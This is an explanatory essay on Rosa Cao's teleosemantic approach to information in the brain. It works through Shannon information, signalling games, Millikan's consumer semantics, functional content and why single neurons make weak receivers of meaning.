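# Rosa Cao's teleosemantic approach to information in the brain

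## Background: correlation, meaning and biological function

Neuroscientists routinely describe neurons as sending information. In *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain*, published in Biology & Philosophy in 2012, Rosa Cao asked in what sense that description is true. A neuron's electrical pulses might merely correlate with something, as smoke correlates with fire, or they might have meaning, as the sentence "there is a fire" does, in which case they could be true or false. Cao earned a doctorate in systems neuroscience and then another in philosophy. Stanford University lists Cao as an associate professor of philosophy and a member of its neuroscience institute.

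Cao concludes that single neurons exchange signals that are at best weakly meaningful. Their activity may correlate richly with the world outside the body, but in Cao's account they have little or no access to meaning about that world, and genuine representation of it requires the whole organism as receiver. Cao bases this conclusion on the requirement that a receiver be able to benefit from signals and respond to them with some flexibility. The argument builds on older work in information theory, game theory and the philosophy of biology.

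### Measuring correlation

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) compares theories of content using signalling systems, the simplest of which has two equally likely states of the world, two signals and two acts. The lantern code of the American Revolution fits this case if the British army is equally likely to come by land or by sea. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern in the tower if the army is coming by land and two if it is coming by sea. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and prepares a defence on land or at the shore.

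How much information do the lanterns carry about the route? Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published in 1948, answers with a quantity called mutual information:

I(S;M) = Σ p(s,m) · log₂ [ p(s,m) / (p(s) · p(m)) ]

Here p(s,m) is the probability that state s and signal m occur together, p(s) and p(m) are their separate probabilities, and the sum is over every pairing of a state with a signal. If the lanterns were independent of the route, p(s,m) would equal p(s)p(m) for every pairing, so each ratio would be 1, each logarithm would be 0, and the total would be 0 bits.

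If the sexton never errs, "land, one lantern" and "sea, two lanterns" each have a probability of 0.5, where chance would give 0.25. The ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the lanterns carry 1 bit, the most there is to learn about a choice between two equally likely routes. If the sexton instead hangs the wrong number on one night in ten, the two correct pairings each have a probability of 0.45 and a logarithm of about 0.85, and the two wrong ones each have a probability of 0.05 and a logarithm of about −2.32. Weighting each logarithm by its probability and adding the results gives about 0.53 bits. An error rate of 10% removes almost half the information because Revere cannot tell on which nights the signal is wrong. MacKay (2003) gets the same figure in a textbook example of a disk drive that flips one bit in ten.

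The formula doesn't include Revere's acts. Revere could misread the code every night and send the defenders to the wrong place, and the lanterns would still carry a full bit. They would also carry a full bit if the sexton always got the code backwards, because anyone who knew he did this could still work out the route from the lanterns.

| Sexton | Revere | Information about the route | Nights with the right defence |
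|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Follows the code | 1 bit | 100% |
| Wrong one night in ten | Follows the code | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Always reversed | Follows the code | 1 bit | 0% |
| Always correct | Does the opposite | 1 bit | 0% |
| Always one lantern | Follows the code | 0 bits | 50% |

### Why correlation is not yet meaning

Correlation is also very common. Any two things that are not perfectly independent share some mutual information, and the brain is so densely wired that this includes nearly any two neurons. The article on mental representation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the rings in a tree stump correlate with the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them. In a 2015 comment on Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition*, Cao wrote that because information is ubiquitous, it is a relief that carrying information might be neither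 necessary nor sufficient for representing something. If it were sufficient, almost everything would represent almost everything else.

Error is harder to explain through correlations or causes alone. A belief, a report or an alarm can be false, and many philosophers think that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent. If a mental state meant whatever causes it, someone who took crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat would not be mistaken, because the paper caused the "cat" state and the state would therefore mean paper as well as cats. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Nobody defends so crude a theory, but more careful versions also have trouble explaining error.

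The most influential of them is Fred Dretske's. In the 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske tried to explain knowledge and thought in terms of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, describes the content of a signal as the condition at its source on which the signal lawfully depends. A signal carries the information that the world is in state S only if, given the signal and certain background conditions, the probability of S is exactly 1, and without the signal it is less than 1. The faultless sexton's lanterns meet this condition. One lantern from the fallible sexton makes a land attack only 90% probable, so it never carries the information that the British are coming by land, even on the nights when they are.

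Sebastián and Artiga raise two problems for Dretske's requirement of probability 1. Hardly any state in nature makes another certain, so hardly anything would carry information. And if a signal has the content S only where S is guaranteed, a signal with that content can never occur without S, so misrepresentation is impossible by definition. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, thought the requirement was a mistake, but that Dretske's general plan could survive it.

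A probability threshold of 0.9 would allow for the sexton's occasional mistakes, but there is no obvious reason to choose 0.9 over 0.8. Later informational theories therefore compare probabilities instead of setting a threshold. Under one such rule, a single lantern represents a land attack if a land attack makes that signal more likely than any other state does, and the signal makes a land attack more likely than any other signal does. This rule allows for error, since the single lantern on the tenth night would still represent a land attack when the British were in their boats.

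The comparison cannot supply its own list of candidates. A signal in the brain correlates with objects outside, with light at the eye and with activity one step back in the visual system. In her comment, Cao takes this to be the real difficulty for purely informational theories, which tend to assume a convenient class of candidates, such as predators or a laboratory's stimuli, when other states may correlate with the signal just as well. Her remedy is to narrow the candidates by considering why anyone posits representations, which is to explain how creatures fit their actions to their circumstances.

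### Senders and receivers

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis modeled how signals help to fit actions to circumstances, using Revere's lanterns as an example. He wanted to show how signs could acquire conventional meanings. In his model, a sender observes the state of the world but can only produce signals, while a receiver sees only the signals but can act. The sender's rule assigns signals to states, and the receiver's rule assigns acts to signals. What each of them gains or loses depends on how the act matches the state.

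In the lantern case, each side has four simple rules to choose from, two that depend on what that side sees and two that do the same thing regardless, which makes sixteen combinations. The historical code and its mirror image, with two lanterns for land, produce the right defence every night. Two other combinations produce the wrong defence every night, and the remaining twelve are right half the time. Only the two perfect combinations are strict Nash equilibria, meaning that either side would do worse if it alone changed its rule. Nothing favours one of these over the other, and in that sense the meaning of a lantern is a convention. There is also a weaker kind of equilibrium. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere ignores the tower, neither can gain by changing alone, so the useless arrangement can persist.

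Lewis assumed rational agents who share an interest and know a good deal about each other. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who works with evolutionary models, dropped the rationality and the shared knowledge in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Natural selection can produce signalling without either, because rules that lead to good outcomes spread and rules that lead to bad ones die out. Trial-and-error learning in a single animal can also produce it, as can imitation of whoever is doing well. However, Shea and colleagues report that when one state is much more common than the other, simulated populations often end up ignoring signals, since acting as if the common state obtained works well enough.

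In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain how Lewis's work fits with Shannon's theory. Shannon assumed a sender and a receiver and worked out what the channel between them had to be like. Lewis worked out why anyone would send signals or listen to them, given a channel.

Skyrms's agents can be very simple. They need only respond differently to different signals and do better or worse as a result, so nothing obvious prevents us from treating parts of an organism, even cells, as senders and receivers. Skyrms thought the model applied inside the brain. In the 2015 comment, Cao was less sure that successive stages of visual processing fit it well.

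Skyrms, however, went back to probabilities to define content. He takes the content of a signal to be the full list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the states, each measured as the logarithm of the new probability over the old. A single lantern from the fallible sexton has the content ⟨0.85, −2.32⟩, because it raises the probability of a land attack from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of a sea attack from 0.5 to 0.1. The same logarithms were used to calculate the 0.53 bits. Such a list is never false in the ordinary way. On the tenth night the lantern indicates the wrong route, but it is still correct that one lantern makes a land attack 90% probable, just as a forecast of a 90% chance of rain does not become false because the day stays dry. The list also depends only on the sexton's habits and the prior odds, so Revere again plays no part in determining the content.

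### Function, and how a signal can be false

Teleosemantics brings the receiver back through biological function. Most teleosemanticists hold that the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping helped the owners of past hearts survive and reproduce, and so explains why hearts exist today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't explain why they exist, so it isn't their function. Because function in this sense depends on history, a part can have a function it is currently unable to perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors can call it defective. Selection over generations is the standard source of functions, but several authors allow learning to create them too.

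A part can fail to do what it is for, which gives philosophers a naturalistic standard of correctness that requires no designer. Dretske used this standard in later work, proposing that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. One of his own examples shows the weakness of this proposal. Certain ocean bacteria steer by tiny internal magnets, which lead them down into oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they swim up to their deaths. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Selection favoured indicating both, because the magnets led the bacteria to oxygen-free water by aligning with the magnetic field.

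Ruth Millikan, who with David Papineau founded teleosemantics in 1984, bases a representation's content on its consumer, the system that uses it, rather than on its producer. The producer and consumer correspond to the sender and receiver in Lewis's model. A signal's content is the condition that had to hold in the world for the consumer's past responses to the signal to succeed in fulfilling the consumer's function. For the bacteria, this favours oxygen-free water as the content, since magnetic north by itself never kept one alive.

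The alarm calls of vervet monkeys show how this allows for error. Vervets have distinct calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call, other vervets look up and move into cover. Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* sets out Millikan's analysis, in which the producer is the monkey that calls and the consumer is the predator-avoidance mechanism of the monkeys that hear it. Moving into cover serves its function only if an eagle is near, so that is what the call means. Young vervets often give the eagle call for birds that are no threat. These calls are false because their content comes from the occasions that made the response useful, which were those when an eagle was near.

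Reliability hardly matters on this account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey loses one unit of feeding by taking cover and the equivalent of a hundred by ignoring a real eagle. Heeding the call then benefits the monkey on average even if only one call in fifty is true. Such a call carries no information about eagles by Dretske's standard, but by Millikan's it means "eagle" every time, even when it is false.

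Critics have mostly objected that determining content by the consumer's needs gives the wrong content, or too much of it. Snapping at a fly feeds a frog only if the fly is free of infection and no crow is standing by, but it would be odd to include those conditions in what the frog sees. Withrington holds that the vervet calls have a similar problem, and would add a condition on the producer, that what a call represents must also be among the things that normally cause animals to give it. This would change which contents the theory assigns, but it would still require a benefit to the consumer and still count the young monkeys' errors as errors.

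For the brain, the more pressing difficulty is identifying the consumer. When one monkey signals to another, it is clear which is the producer and which is the consumer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that, within a single animal, Millikan sometimes treats producer and consumer as different subsystems and sometimes as the same system at an earlier and a later time, and that she does not seem to require a consumer to be capable of cognition. This leaves open whether a single neuron, which receives pulses from thousands of others and either fires or does not, can be a consumer at all.

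## What a receiver must do for a signal to have meaning

Before deciding whether a neuron can be a consumer, Cao (2012) sets two requirements that any receiver must meet for the signals it receives to have meaning. The receiver must be competent, meaning that it can use those signals to extract rewards from its environment. It must also have some flexibility in how it responds to the signals.

Both requirements concern the receiver alone. In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga takes Cao to hold that an adequate receiver determines both whether a state represents and what it represents, so that nothing needs to have the function of sending. Artiga also quotes Cao's requirement that a receiver's actions make a difference to "its own outcomes". A furnace that responds to a thermostat does not meet this requirement, because the people in the house benefit from the heat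 and the furnace does not.

### Competence and flexibility

The lantern code can illustrate both requirements, although neither the example nor its numbers come from Cao. Suppose Revere scores 1 for the right defence and 0 for the wrong one, and land and sea attacks are equally likely. If he ignores the tower, he picks the right defence half the time and averages 0.5 a night. If he follows the sexton who errs one night in ten, he averages 0.9. Following the lanterns therefore raises his average by 0.4, and a competent receiver is one that can obtain this kind of gain.

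If Revere were locked in a room overlooking the tower, he would see the same lanterns, and they would still carry 0.53 bits about the route. But nothing he did would affect the defence, so he would do equally well however he interpreted them. A real prisoner would still understand the lanterns because he had learned the code while he was free. A creature that had always been in this position could not have learned a code or evolved one by natural selection, because no response to a lantern would ever have been better for it than another. Since no response would be the right one, a lantern could not mislead the creature either.

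A receiver's competence also depends on its circumstances. If 95% of attacks come by land, Revere chooses the right defence 95% of the time by ignoring the lanterns and always defending the land side, but only 90% of the time by following them. Even when he sees two lanterns, the chance of a sea attack is only about 32%, so he should still defend the land side. The lanterns carry a little over 0.1 bits of information about the route, but with only two defences to choose from, he can't use it to make a better choice.

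Now suppose that Revere is free again and attacks are evenly split, but he is under orders to follow the code and cannot bring himself to disobey. He earns 0.9 a night, so he is competent. Then the sexton starts hanging the lanterns backwards, still making a mistake one night in ten. The obedient Revere's earnings fall to 0.1. A more flexible Revere could go back to ignoring the tower and earn 0.5, or learn the reversed code and earn 0.9 again. For the obedient Revere, a lantern works much as a lever does. It determines what he does, and once we know that, it is hard to see what we would add by saying that it also informs him.

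Skyrms's minimal agents come close to being competent in Cao's sense, since how well they do depends on how they respond. Flexibility is a stronger requirement, but how much stronger depends on how we interpret it. A receiver might be flexible because it can respond differently to the same signal on different occasions, as Revere would if he weighed the lanterns against a scout's report, or because it can change its rule for responding over time.

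The choice matters because the responses in the standard examples of animal signalling look rather rigid. Artiga suggests that teleosemantics has been easy to apply to the frog's tongue-snap because stimulus and behaviour are so closely connected there. Vervet monkeys are not much more flexible. In the playback experiments that Withrington describes, leopard calls sent them running into trees and snake calls made them look down and search the vegetation, and these responses varied little with the setting. The ethologists took this as evidence that the calls pick out kinds of predator and do not merely express alarm. If meaning required flexibility on each occasion, the same evidence would count against the calls having meaning. The other reading, which requires only that the response can change over generations, is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy, since evolution can change almost any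 response given enough time.

Standard teleosemantics avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require flexibility. In Artiga's formulation, the sender must have the function of producing the signal in a certain state of the world, and the receiver must have the function of producing a certain act when the signal comes, which a reflex can do. Artiga therefore attributes the problems with competence and flexibility to Cao's own version of the theory.

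### Must the sender gain too?

In *Signaling without Cooperation*, Artiga defends a further condition, accepted by most teleosemanticists, that sender and receiver must have evolved together so that the success of each helps explain the success of the other. A sender would stop signalling if it gained nothing from the receiver's behaviour, and a receiver would stop attending to signals that didn't benefit it. Their interests must overlap but need not be identical. Artiga lists Cao's 2012 paper among the works that challenge this condition, along with papers by Kim Sterelny and Ulrich Stegmann.

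The challenge comes from predators that imitate their prey's signals. Artiga discusses Stegmann's example of the firefly *Photuris versicolor*, whose females answer the flashes of courting *Photinus* males as a willing *Photinus* female would, and eat the males that approach. The flash seems to mean that a willing *Photinus* female is there, which is why we say that it deceives the male. Yet predator and prey have no common interest here, and the predator did not evolve to flash when willing *Photinus* females are present.

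If the receiver alone determines content, there is no puzzle about why a firefly's flash means "willing female" whoever makes it. It has that meaning because approaching flashes of that type benefited past males when a willing female was making them.

Artiga thinks that the cooperation condition can survive too. One reply is that the predator's flash is not a signal, and the male only mistakes it for one. The larvae of a certain blister beetle cluster into a shape that looks and smells like a female bee, and male bees try to mate with it. We can explain their mistake without supposing that the cluster is a bee. The comparison is neat, but it seems implausible that a firefly could mistake something for a *signal*, and the explanation only requires that he takes a female to be there.

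Another reply is that the predator's flash has the ordinary meaning because it is in effect a copy of the flashes between cooperating fireflies and inherits its meaning from them. If *Photinus* females began to flash more brightly, selection would push the predators to do the same. Stegmann had objected that no direct causal link connects the two flashes, as one does when a parrot copies "hello". Artiga answers that behaviour can be copied between species with different bodies. Sticklebacks, for example, can learn to fear pike from minnows that have encountered pike, and can pass the reaction on to other minnows. But the fish watch each other, whereas the fireflies' resemblance arises over generations of selection, so the answer works only if that process counts as copying.

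Artiga also considers treating the flash-producing mechanisms of both species as a single biological kind, which on the whole shares an interest with the males. He admits that this is his most revisionary proposal. It implies that a predator's flash mechanism fails in one of its functions when she catches her prey.

Receiver-only theories also have awkward results. Male wolf spiders court by waving and tapping their forelegs, and a species of jumping spider uses the display to find wolf spiders to eat. Artiga points out that, on Stegmann's theory, the courtship dance means "food" when only a jumping spider is watching, whereas on the standard theory it still means "male ready to mate". Artiga directs this argument at Stegmann, but it looks equally troublesome for Cao, since a hunting jumping spider plainly gains from responding to the dance and may well be flexible in how it stalks.

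### How use fixes content

Competence and flexibility determine which receivers can have meaningful signals, but not what a given signal means. Cao worked on that second question with Nicholas Shea and Peter Godfrey-Smith, and their definition gives the sender a larger role.

Shea and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content. They express a signal's informational content more simply than Skyrms did, as a list of each state's probability given the signal. Its functional content is a list of how much each state contributes to keeping sender and receiver using the signal as they do. A signal has functional content only if evolution, learning or some other selection process keeps the pair at an equilibrium, and only if the receiver responds to it differently from at least one other signal.

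To calculate it, we start from what each party would earn without signals. Let A* be the best single act available to a receiver that ignores signals. Each party's baseline is its average payoff from that act:

baseline = Σ P(Sᵢ) · v(A*|Sᵢ)

Here P(Sᵢ) is the probability of state Sᵢ and v is the party's payoff. We then take a signal M and ask, for each state, whether both parties do better than their baselines when the receiver responds to M as it usually does. If either does not, the state gets a score of zero. Otherwise its score is

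xᵢ = P(Sᵢ|M) · Σⱼ P(Aⱼ|M) · d(Aⱼ|Sᵢ)

where P(Aⱼ|M) is the probability that the receiver responds to M with act Aⱼ, and d is the smaller of the two parties' gains over their baselines. Dividing every score by their total gives a list that adds up to 1.

The lantern example assumes that the sexton shares Revere's payoffs and cannot help his occasional errors. The baseline is 0.5. When Revere sees one lantern, he defends the land side, which earns 1 if the attack comes by land and 0 if it comes by sea. The land attack scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the sea attack scores zero, so the functional content is ⟨1, 0⟩, or "land". The informational content on Skyrms's account is ⟨0.9, 0.1⟩, which rules nothing out. So the lantern on the tenth night is false by the functional measure but cannot be false by Skyrms's.

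The two kinds of content differ in another way in a case that Shea and colleagues call partial pooling. In each of three equally likely states, one act gives both parties a payoff of 1 and the other acts give them nothing. The sender sends M1 in both S1 and S2, and uses the other signals only in S3. On receiving M1, the receiver performs A1 with probability y and A2 otherwise. Some simulated populations settle into this arrangement. The informational content of M1 is ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩ whatever the receiver does.

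The functional content depends on y. Without signals the receiver would be right a third of the time, so the baseline is about 0.33. If y is 0.6, the average payoff after M1 is 0.6 in S1 and 0.4 in S2. These beat the baseline by about 0.27 and 0.07, so the functional content is ⟨0.8, 0.2, 0⟩. If y is 0.7, the payoff in S2 drops to 0.3, below the baseline, and the content becomes ⟨1, 0, 0⟩. M1 then means S1 alone, so the sender makes a false statement every time it sends M1 in S2, even though only the receiver's habits have changed.

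This may seem an odd way for a signal to become false, but the definition gives a more natural result for deception. In a mating game that Shea and colleagues adapt from earlier biological work, males are of high or low quality. Mating with a high-quality male is worth 2 to each party. Mating with a low-quality male is worth 2 to him and 0 to the female. If they don't mate, both get 1. High-quality males always give a costly display, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept half the males that display. At this equilibrium, a displaying male is as likely to be of low quality as of high, so the display's informational content is ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩.

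Without signals, a female would do best to refuse, which earns her 1, so that is her baseline. Accepting half the displays earns her 1.5 on average when the male is of high quality and 0.5 when he is not. Only the high-quality state gives her more than the baseline, so the functional content of the display is ⟨1, 0⟩, "high quality". A low-quality male that displays is sending a false signal. If the female accepts him, he benefits at her expense, which Shea and colleagues call deception. If she refuses, it is attempted deception.

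Skyrms had used a looser test, on which a signal misinforms if it raises the probability of a state that does not obtain. By this test, M1 always misinforms in the pooling case, because it raises the probabilities of both S1 and S2 when only one obtains. Shea and colleagues object that a sender can be vague, even for selfish reasons, without deceiving anyone. In their example, the sender hides which of two states obtains so that the receiver will choose an act worth 10 to the sender and 8 to the receiver. The receiver would have earned 10 if it had known the state, but 8 is still above its baseline, and the signal's content, that one of the two states obtains, is true.

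Since both sender and receiver must do better than their baselines, this definition includes a condition very similar to the cooperation condition that Artiga defends. If there is no state in which both benefit, the signal has no shared functional content. Shea and colleagues describe a game in which the sender gains from a signal only in S1 and the receiver only in S2, and suggest recording a separate content for each. They leave open whether there is also a principled way to define a shared content here. The receiver's own content would be much closer to the 2012 view as Artiga describes it.

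The restriction to equilibria is also open to dispute. On the functional definition, signals in a code that is still evolving have no content yet, but Birch (2014), in *Propositional Content in Signalling Systems*, defines content so that signals can be true or false even when the system is not at equilibrium.

A more basic problem appears if we apply the formula to vervets, whose alarm calls Shea and colleagues treat as one of the simplest cases of functional content. In the earlier invented figures, a monkey loses one unit of feeding by taking cover and a hundred by ignoring a real eagle. Without calls, a monkey could always take cover, for a payoff of −1, so its baseline is at least −1. Taking cover is the best response to a real eagle, but it also earns −1. This never beats the baseline, which averages over days with and without eagles, so the eagle scores zero and the call has no functional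 content, even though it may save the monkey's life. Comparing payoffs within each state would solve this, since with an eagle overhead −1 is far better than −100. Shea and colleagues mention more local baselines as a possible answer to a related problem, in games where signalling itself lowers payoffs, but they do not work one out.

### Does benefit pick out the right content?

Even with a better baseline, the state in which the response brings the most benefit can be the wrong one. The formula needs a list of states, and its result depends on how finely we divide them. Withrington notes that a leopard that has just eaten is usually no danger to a vervet, so running into a tree usually helps only when the leopard is hungry. If we list hungry and well-fed leopards separately, the call would mean "hungry leopard", and a monkey that called at a well-fed leopard in plain view would be wrong.

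Karen Neander and Paul Pietroski raised this problem in the 1990s for states inside a single animal. Millikan had said that a male hoverfly's mate detector represents female hoverflies. Neander replied that the detector evolved only because of matings with fertile females that lived long enough to reproduce, so by Millikan's reasoning it should represent only those females. Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, whose attraction to red leads them up a hill, away from predators called snorfs. Their response to red evolved because it kept them away from snorfs, so by the same reasoning it should represent the absence of snorfs, even though kimus cannot tell a snorf from anything else.

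Millikan accepted this conclusion about the kimus but not the one about the hoverflies. She argued that the male hoverfly's detector is not sensitive to any sign of fertility. Withrington finds this unconvincing because Millikan's notion of sensitivity amounts to correlation, and the detector did correlate with fertility on the occasions that mattered for selection.

Withrington decides which contents are right by looking at what ethologists say when they explain behaviour. Common marmosets give a particular call when they see insects but not when they see fruit, and a recording of it makes other marmosets search where they have previously found insects. Ethologists say that the call signals insects. Marmosets benefit from eating insects largely because of the protein, so a theory based only on benefit would imply that the call means "protein". Spix's disc-winged bats call from inside the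 rolled leaves where they roost, and the calls guide others in their group to the roost. The leaves protect the bats from predators, but ethologists say that the calls signal the roost's location rather than safety.

To fix this, Withrington also requires the content to be a normal cause of the signal. If several conditions meet both requirements, the content is the one whose benefit most directly explains why the system evolved. For example, a frog's tongue-snap succeeds by catching food, which it does by catching flies, which it does by catching small moving objects. Food provides the most important benefit, but a frog can starve among motionless food, so being nutritious does not trigger the snap. According to Withrington, being a fly does, because a living fly moves itself and so produces the moving image the frog responds to. The frog therefore represents flies. The same reasoning gives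 the contents "leopard", "insect" and "roost" for the calls, and only "red" for the kimus.

The repair depends on a fine judgement about what counts as a cause. Neander, from whom Withrington adapts the causal condition, thought that it excluded flies as content and left only something like small moving objects. And if being a fly counts as a cause because it explains how the fly moves, a leopard's hunger might seem to count too, since hungry leopards move differently from well-fed ones. Withrington answers that vervets respond to a leopard whether or not it is hungry. That is plausible, but it makes the content of the call depend on what the caller can detect as well as on what the hearers need. If Cao accepted the repair, the receiver's competence and flexibility could still determine whether a signal has meaning, but the receiver alone could no longer determine what the signal means.

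## Why single neurons fall short

In the second half of the 2012 paper, Cao turns from signalling in general to the brain, where the usual candidates for signals are action potentials, the electrical pulses that neurons fire. To see why Cao finds this signalling "only weakly semantic at best", we can test a single neuron against the same two requirements we applied to Revere.

### What a neuron can do and what it can gain

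When a pulse from one neuron reaches a synapse, a narrow gap between two neurons, it releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. A typical neuron in the cortex has thousands of synapses. If their combined effect crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse, which is much the same whatever caused it. A neuron in the visual cortex that responds when a fly goes past would respond in the same way if an experimenter released the same chemicals at the same synapses.

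A neuron's total input and its condition at the time determine whether it fires, so relative to that total input, it resembles the Revere who cannot disobey. Its response looks more flexible relative to a single synapse. The same incoming pulse may or may not lead to firing, depending on what arrives elsewhere, much as Revere's response to a lantern might depend on a scout's report. Synapses also strengthen and weaken with experience, which changes how the neuron responds in future. A neuron therefore probably meets the flexibility requirement on a generous reading.

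Competence is harder, because it isn't clear what would count as a reward for a neuron. In most teleosemantic examples, the rewards are survival and reproduction. Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, contrasts neurons with bacteria that release a signalling molecule when crowded. Their neighbours can respond by forming a film that keeps the colony near nutrients, which benefits the bacteria that signalled. Most neurons never divide, so they leave no descendants, and natural selection cannot favour one neuron in a brain over another.

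Neurons need oxygen and sugar, and more blood flows to active parts of the brain. Cao had an interest in this supply as a neuroscientist, and Stanford University lists among Cao's publications a 2008 paper proposing that blood flow also affects neural activity. But the extra blood follows activity of any kind, and neighbouring cells share it, so a neuron that fired at the wrong moments would presumably get as much as one that fired at the right ones.

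Growth factors are a better candidate. In the developing nervous system, many neurons die unless the cells they connect to supply these chemicals, so a neuron can benefit from making the right connections. But the benefit comes from other cells in the same body. If signals mean anything to such a neuron, they are presumably about its neighbours and not about the world outside the body.

Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, discuss the proposal that learning from reward and punishment can give neurons functions of their own by selecting among neural connections. If so, the animal's food might count as the neuron's reward. But it is the animal that eats the food, and very little of its success depends on any one neuron. Rathkopf credits Cao with showing this and considers it a more fundamental problem than the neuron's lack of descendants. Most neurons don't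 reliably cause any behaviour of the whole animal, so we cannot work out what their pulses mean from the behaviour that follows.

The Mauthner cell, a giant neuron found in many fish, is one exception. A single pulse in it can set off an escape from a predator. Although the neuron makes a large difference, escaping is still something the fish does.

A whole animal meets both requirements much more easily. A rat that learns which of two tones comes before food will eat more, and if the experimenter swaps the tones, the rat can learn the new arrangement. Cao thinks genuine representation of the outside world requires this kind of receiver, to which any particular set of neurons contributes only a little.

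### Does correlation help?

The fact that a visual neuron's firing correlates with balls does not by itself show that the neuron represents a ball, because its firing may correlate even more closely with the activity of the neurons that supply its input.

Sebastián and Artiga develop this problem with a red object moving in front of someone. One pathway in the visual system processes colour, another processes motion, and a later stage combines the results. The combined state ought to represent a red moving object. But the object affects the combined state through the earlier motion state, and when the brain mistakes a still red object for a moving one, both states occur without a moving object. Sebastián and Artiga therefore expect the combined state to correlate at least as well with the motion state as with the object. A theory that fixes content by comparing probabilities might then imply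 that the combined state represents another brain state.

The example doesn't quite work as it stands. Dan Ryder, in a second comment on Sebastián and Artiga, points out that the motion state also occurs when green or blue things move, and then the combined state for red does not follow. To see how much this matters, suppose that one moving object in ten is red, that each of the three steps (detecting colour, detecting motion and combining them) works 95% of the time, and that there are no false alarms.

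| What has occurred | Chance of the combined state |
|---|---|
| A red object is moving | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86% |
| The motion state | 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 9% |
| The colour state and the motion state together | 95% |

The object predicts the combined state much better than the motion state does. Sebastián and Artiga had anticipated that most moving things might not be red, and answered that the problem would return for whichever colour was most common. With these numbers, though, it would return only if more than 95% of moving things shared that colour. The last row shows Ryder's repair, in which the colour and motion states *together* predict the combined state better than the object does, because fewer steps remain that could go wrong. So a theory based only on correlation still gives the wrong answer.

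In her comment, Cao raises a different objection, based on perceptual invariance. A ball produces very different patterns of light at the eye, and different activity in the early visual system, depending on its distance, its angle and the lighting. Later stages of vision respond to the ball in much the same way despite these differences. Cao argues that a late state can therefore correlate better with the ball than with any of the early states that help cause the late one.

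This is right if we start from the late state. Suppose ten early patterns are equally common and each leads to the same late state. When the late state occurs, there is almost certainly a ball, but each pattern has only a 10% chance of having occurred. Sebastián and Artiga's first condition, however, compares probabilities in the other direction, and the late state is at least as likely given a pattern as it is given the ball. Invariance therefore helps less than Cao suggests, unless another brain state is a better sign of each pattern, in which case their second condition excludes that pattern.

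Cao uses function, rather than correlation, to determine what a state represents, as with the convenient lists of candidates. An animal's states represent external things when it has to act on those things, and some can represent its other states when it has to revise or control them. For doubtful cases, Cao recommends Shea's test of identifying which correlation helps the system perform its task. For example, the animal would miss the ball if the combined state still correlated with the motion state but no longer correlated with moving objects.

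Sebastián and Artiga worry that such a precise notion of function would make the notion of information unnecessary. Cao replies that this would be no loss, since scientists could still use correlations as evidence of functions, which are harder to observe.

The remedy works because catching the ball matters to the animal. A downstream neuron considered by itself has no ball to catch and only receives input from other neurons. Function can connect the neuron's firing to the outside world only through the animal's needs.

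### Neurons, synapses or glia?

Neurons may have been the wrong parts to examine. In *Signaling in the Brain*, Cao (2014) reasons that if the brain's function is to process signals, its functional units are whichever parts send and receive them. Neurons are the default choice, but synapses fit the picture of signalling by action potentials better. A synapse has one sending side and one receiving side, while a neuron combines thousands of inputs and passes its output to many other cells. Artiga quotes Godfrey-Smith's related worry that we could describe the same firing as a signal, as receiving one or as sending another, depending on how we divide up the network.

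Cao's other candidates are glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, especially a type called astrocytes. Researchers disagreed for decades about whether astrocytes signal. Quanta Magazine's *These Cells Spark Electricity in the Brain. They're Not Neurons* (2023) describes a study that helps explain the disagreement. Only some astrocytes can signal, so the results depended on which ones a laboratory had sampled.

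None of these alternatives would make the receiver more competent. A synapse is even less likely than a neuron to obtain anything from the outside world, and an astrocyte has no obvious advantage. Choosing a smaller unit therefore strengthens the case for an organism-level receiver. Cao also asks whether signalling will still be the best model of brain function if we move beyond neurons. If it isn't, we may no longer need to ask what one part of the brain is signalling to another.

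Larger units are more promising. Artiga answers the worry about dividing up the network by noting that neuroscientists already argue productively about which part sends to which. On one view of face recognition, the occipital face area detects faces and sends its output to the fusiform face area, which identifies them. On a rival view, the fusiform area makes the first rough classification and the occipital area adds detail. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still classify something as a face, which counts against the first view. Such evidence can identify senders and receivers without showing that the receiver gains anything.

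### What bit rates measure

Rathkopf accepts Cao's point that single neurons exchange little or no meaning. But he argues that it is too simple to say they carry only Shannon information and that meaning appears at higher levels, because measurements of the information in a neuron's firing already depend on assumptions about what the neuron is for.

The measurements come from experiments in which researchers hold an animal still, present stimuli and record from one neuron. Rathkopf cites an auditory neuron in the frog that carries 133 bits per second at a coding efficiency of 90%. Efficiency is the share of the variability in a neuron's firing that carries information about the stimulus, so this neuron's firing must vary by about 148 bits per second in total. The lanterns of the sexton who makes a mistake one night in ten are 53% efficient, since they vary by 1 bit a night and carry 0.53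 bits about the route. A sensory neuron in the cricket carries 294 bits per second, more than the frog's, but at 50% efficiency.

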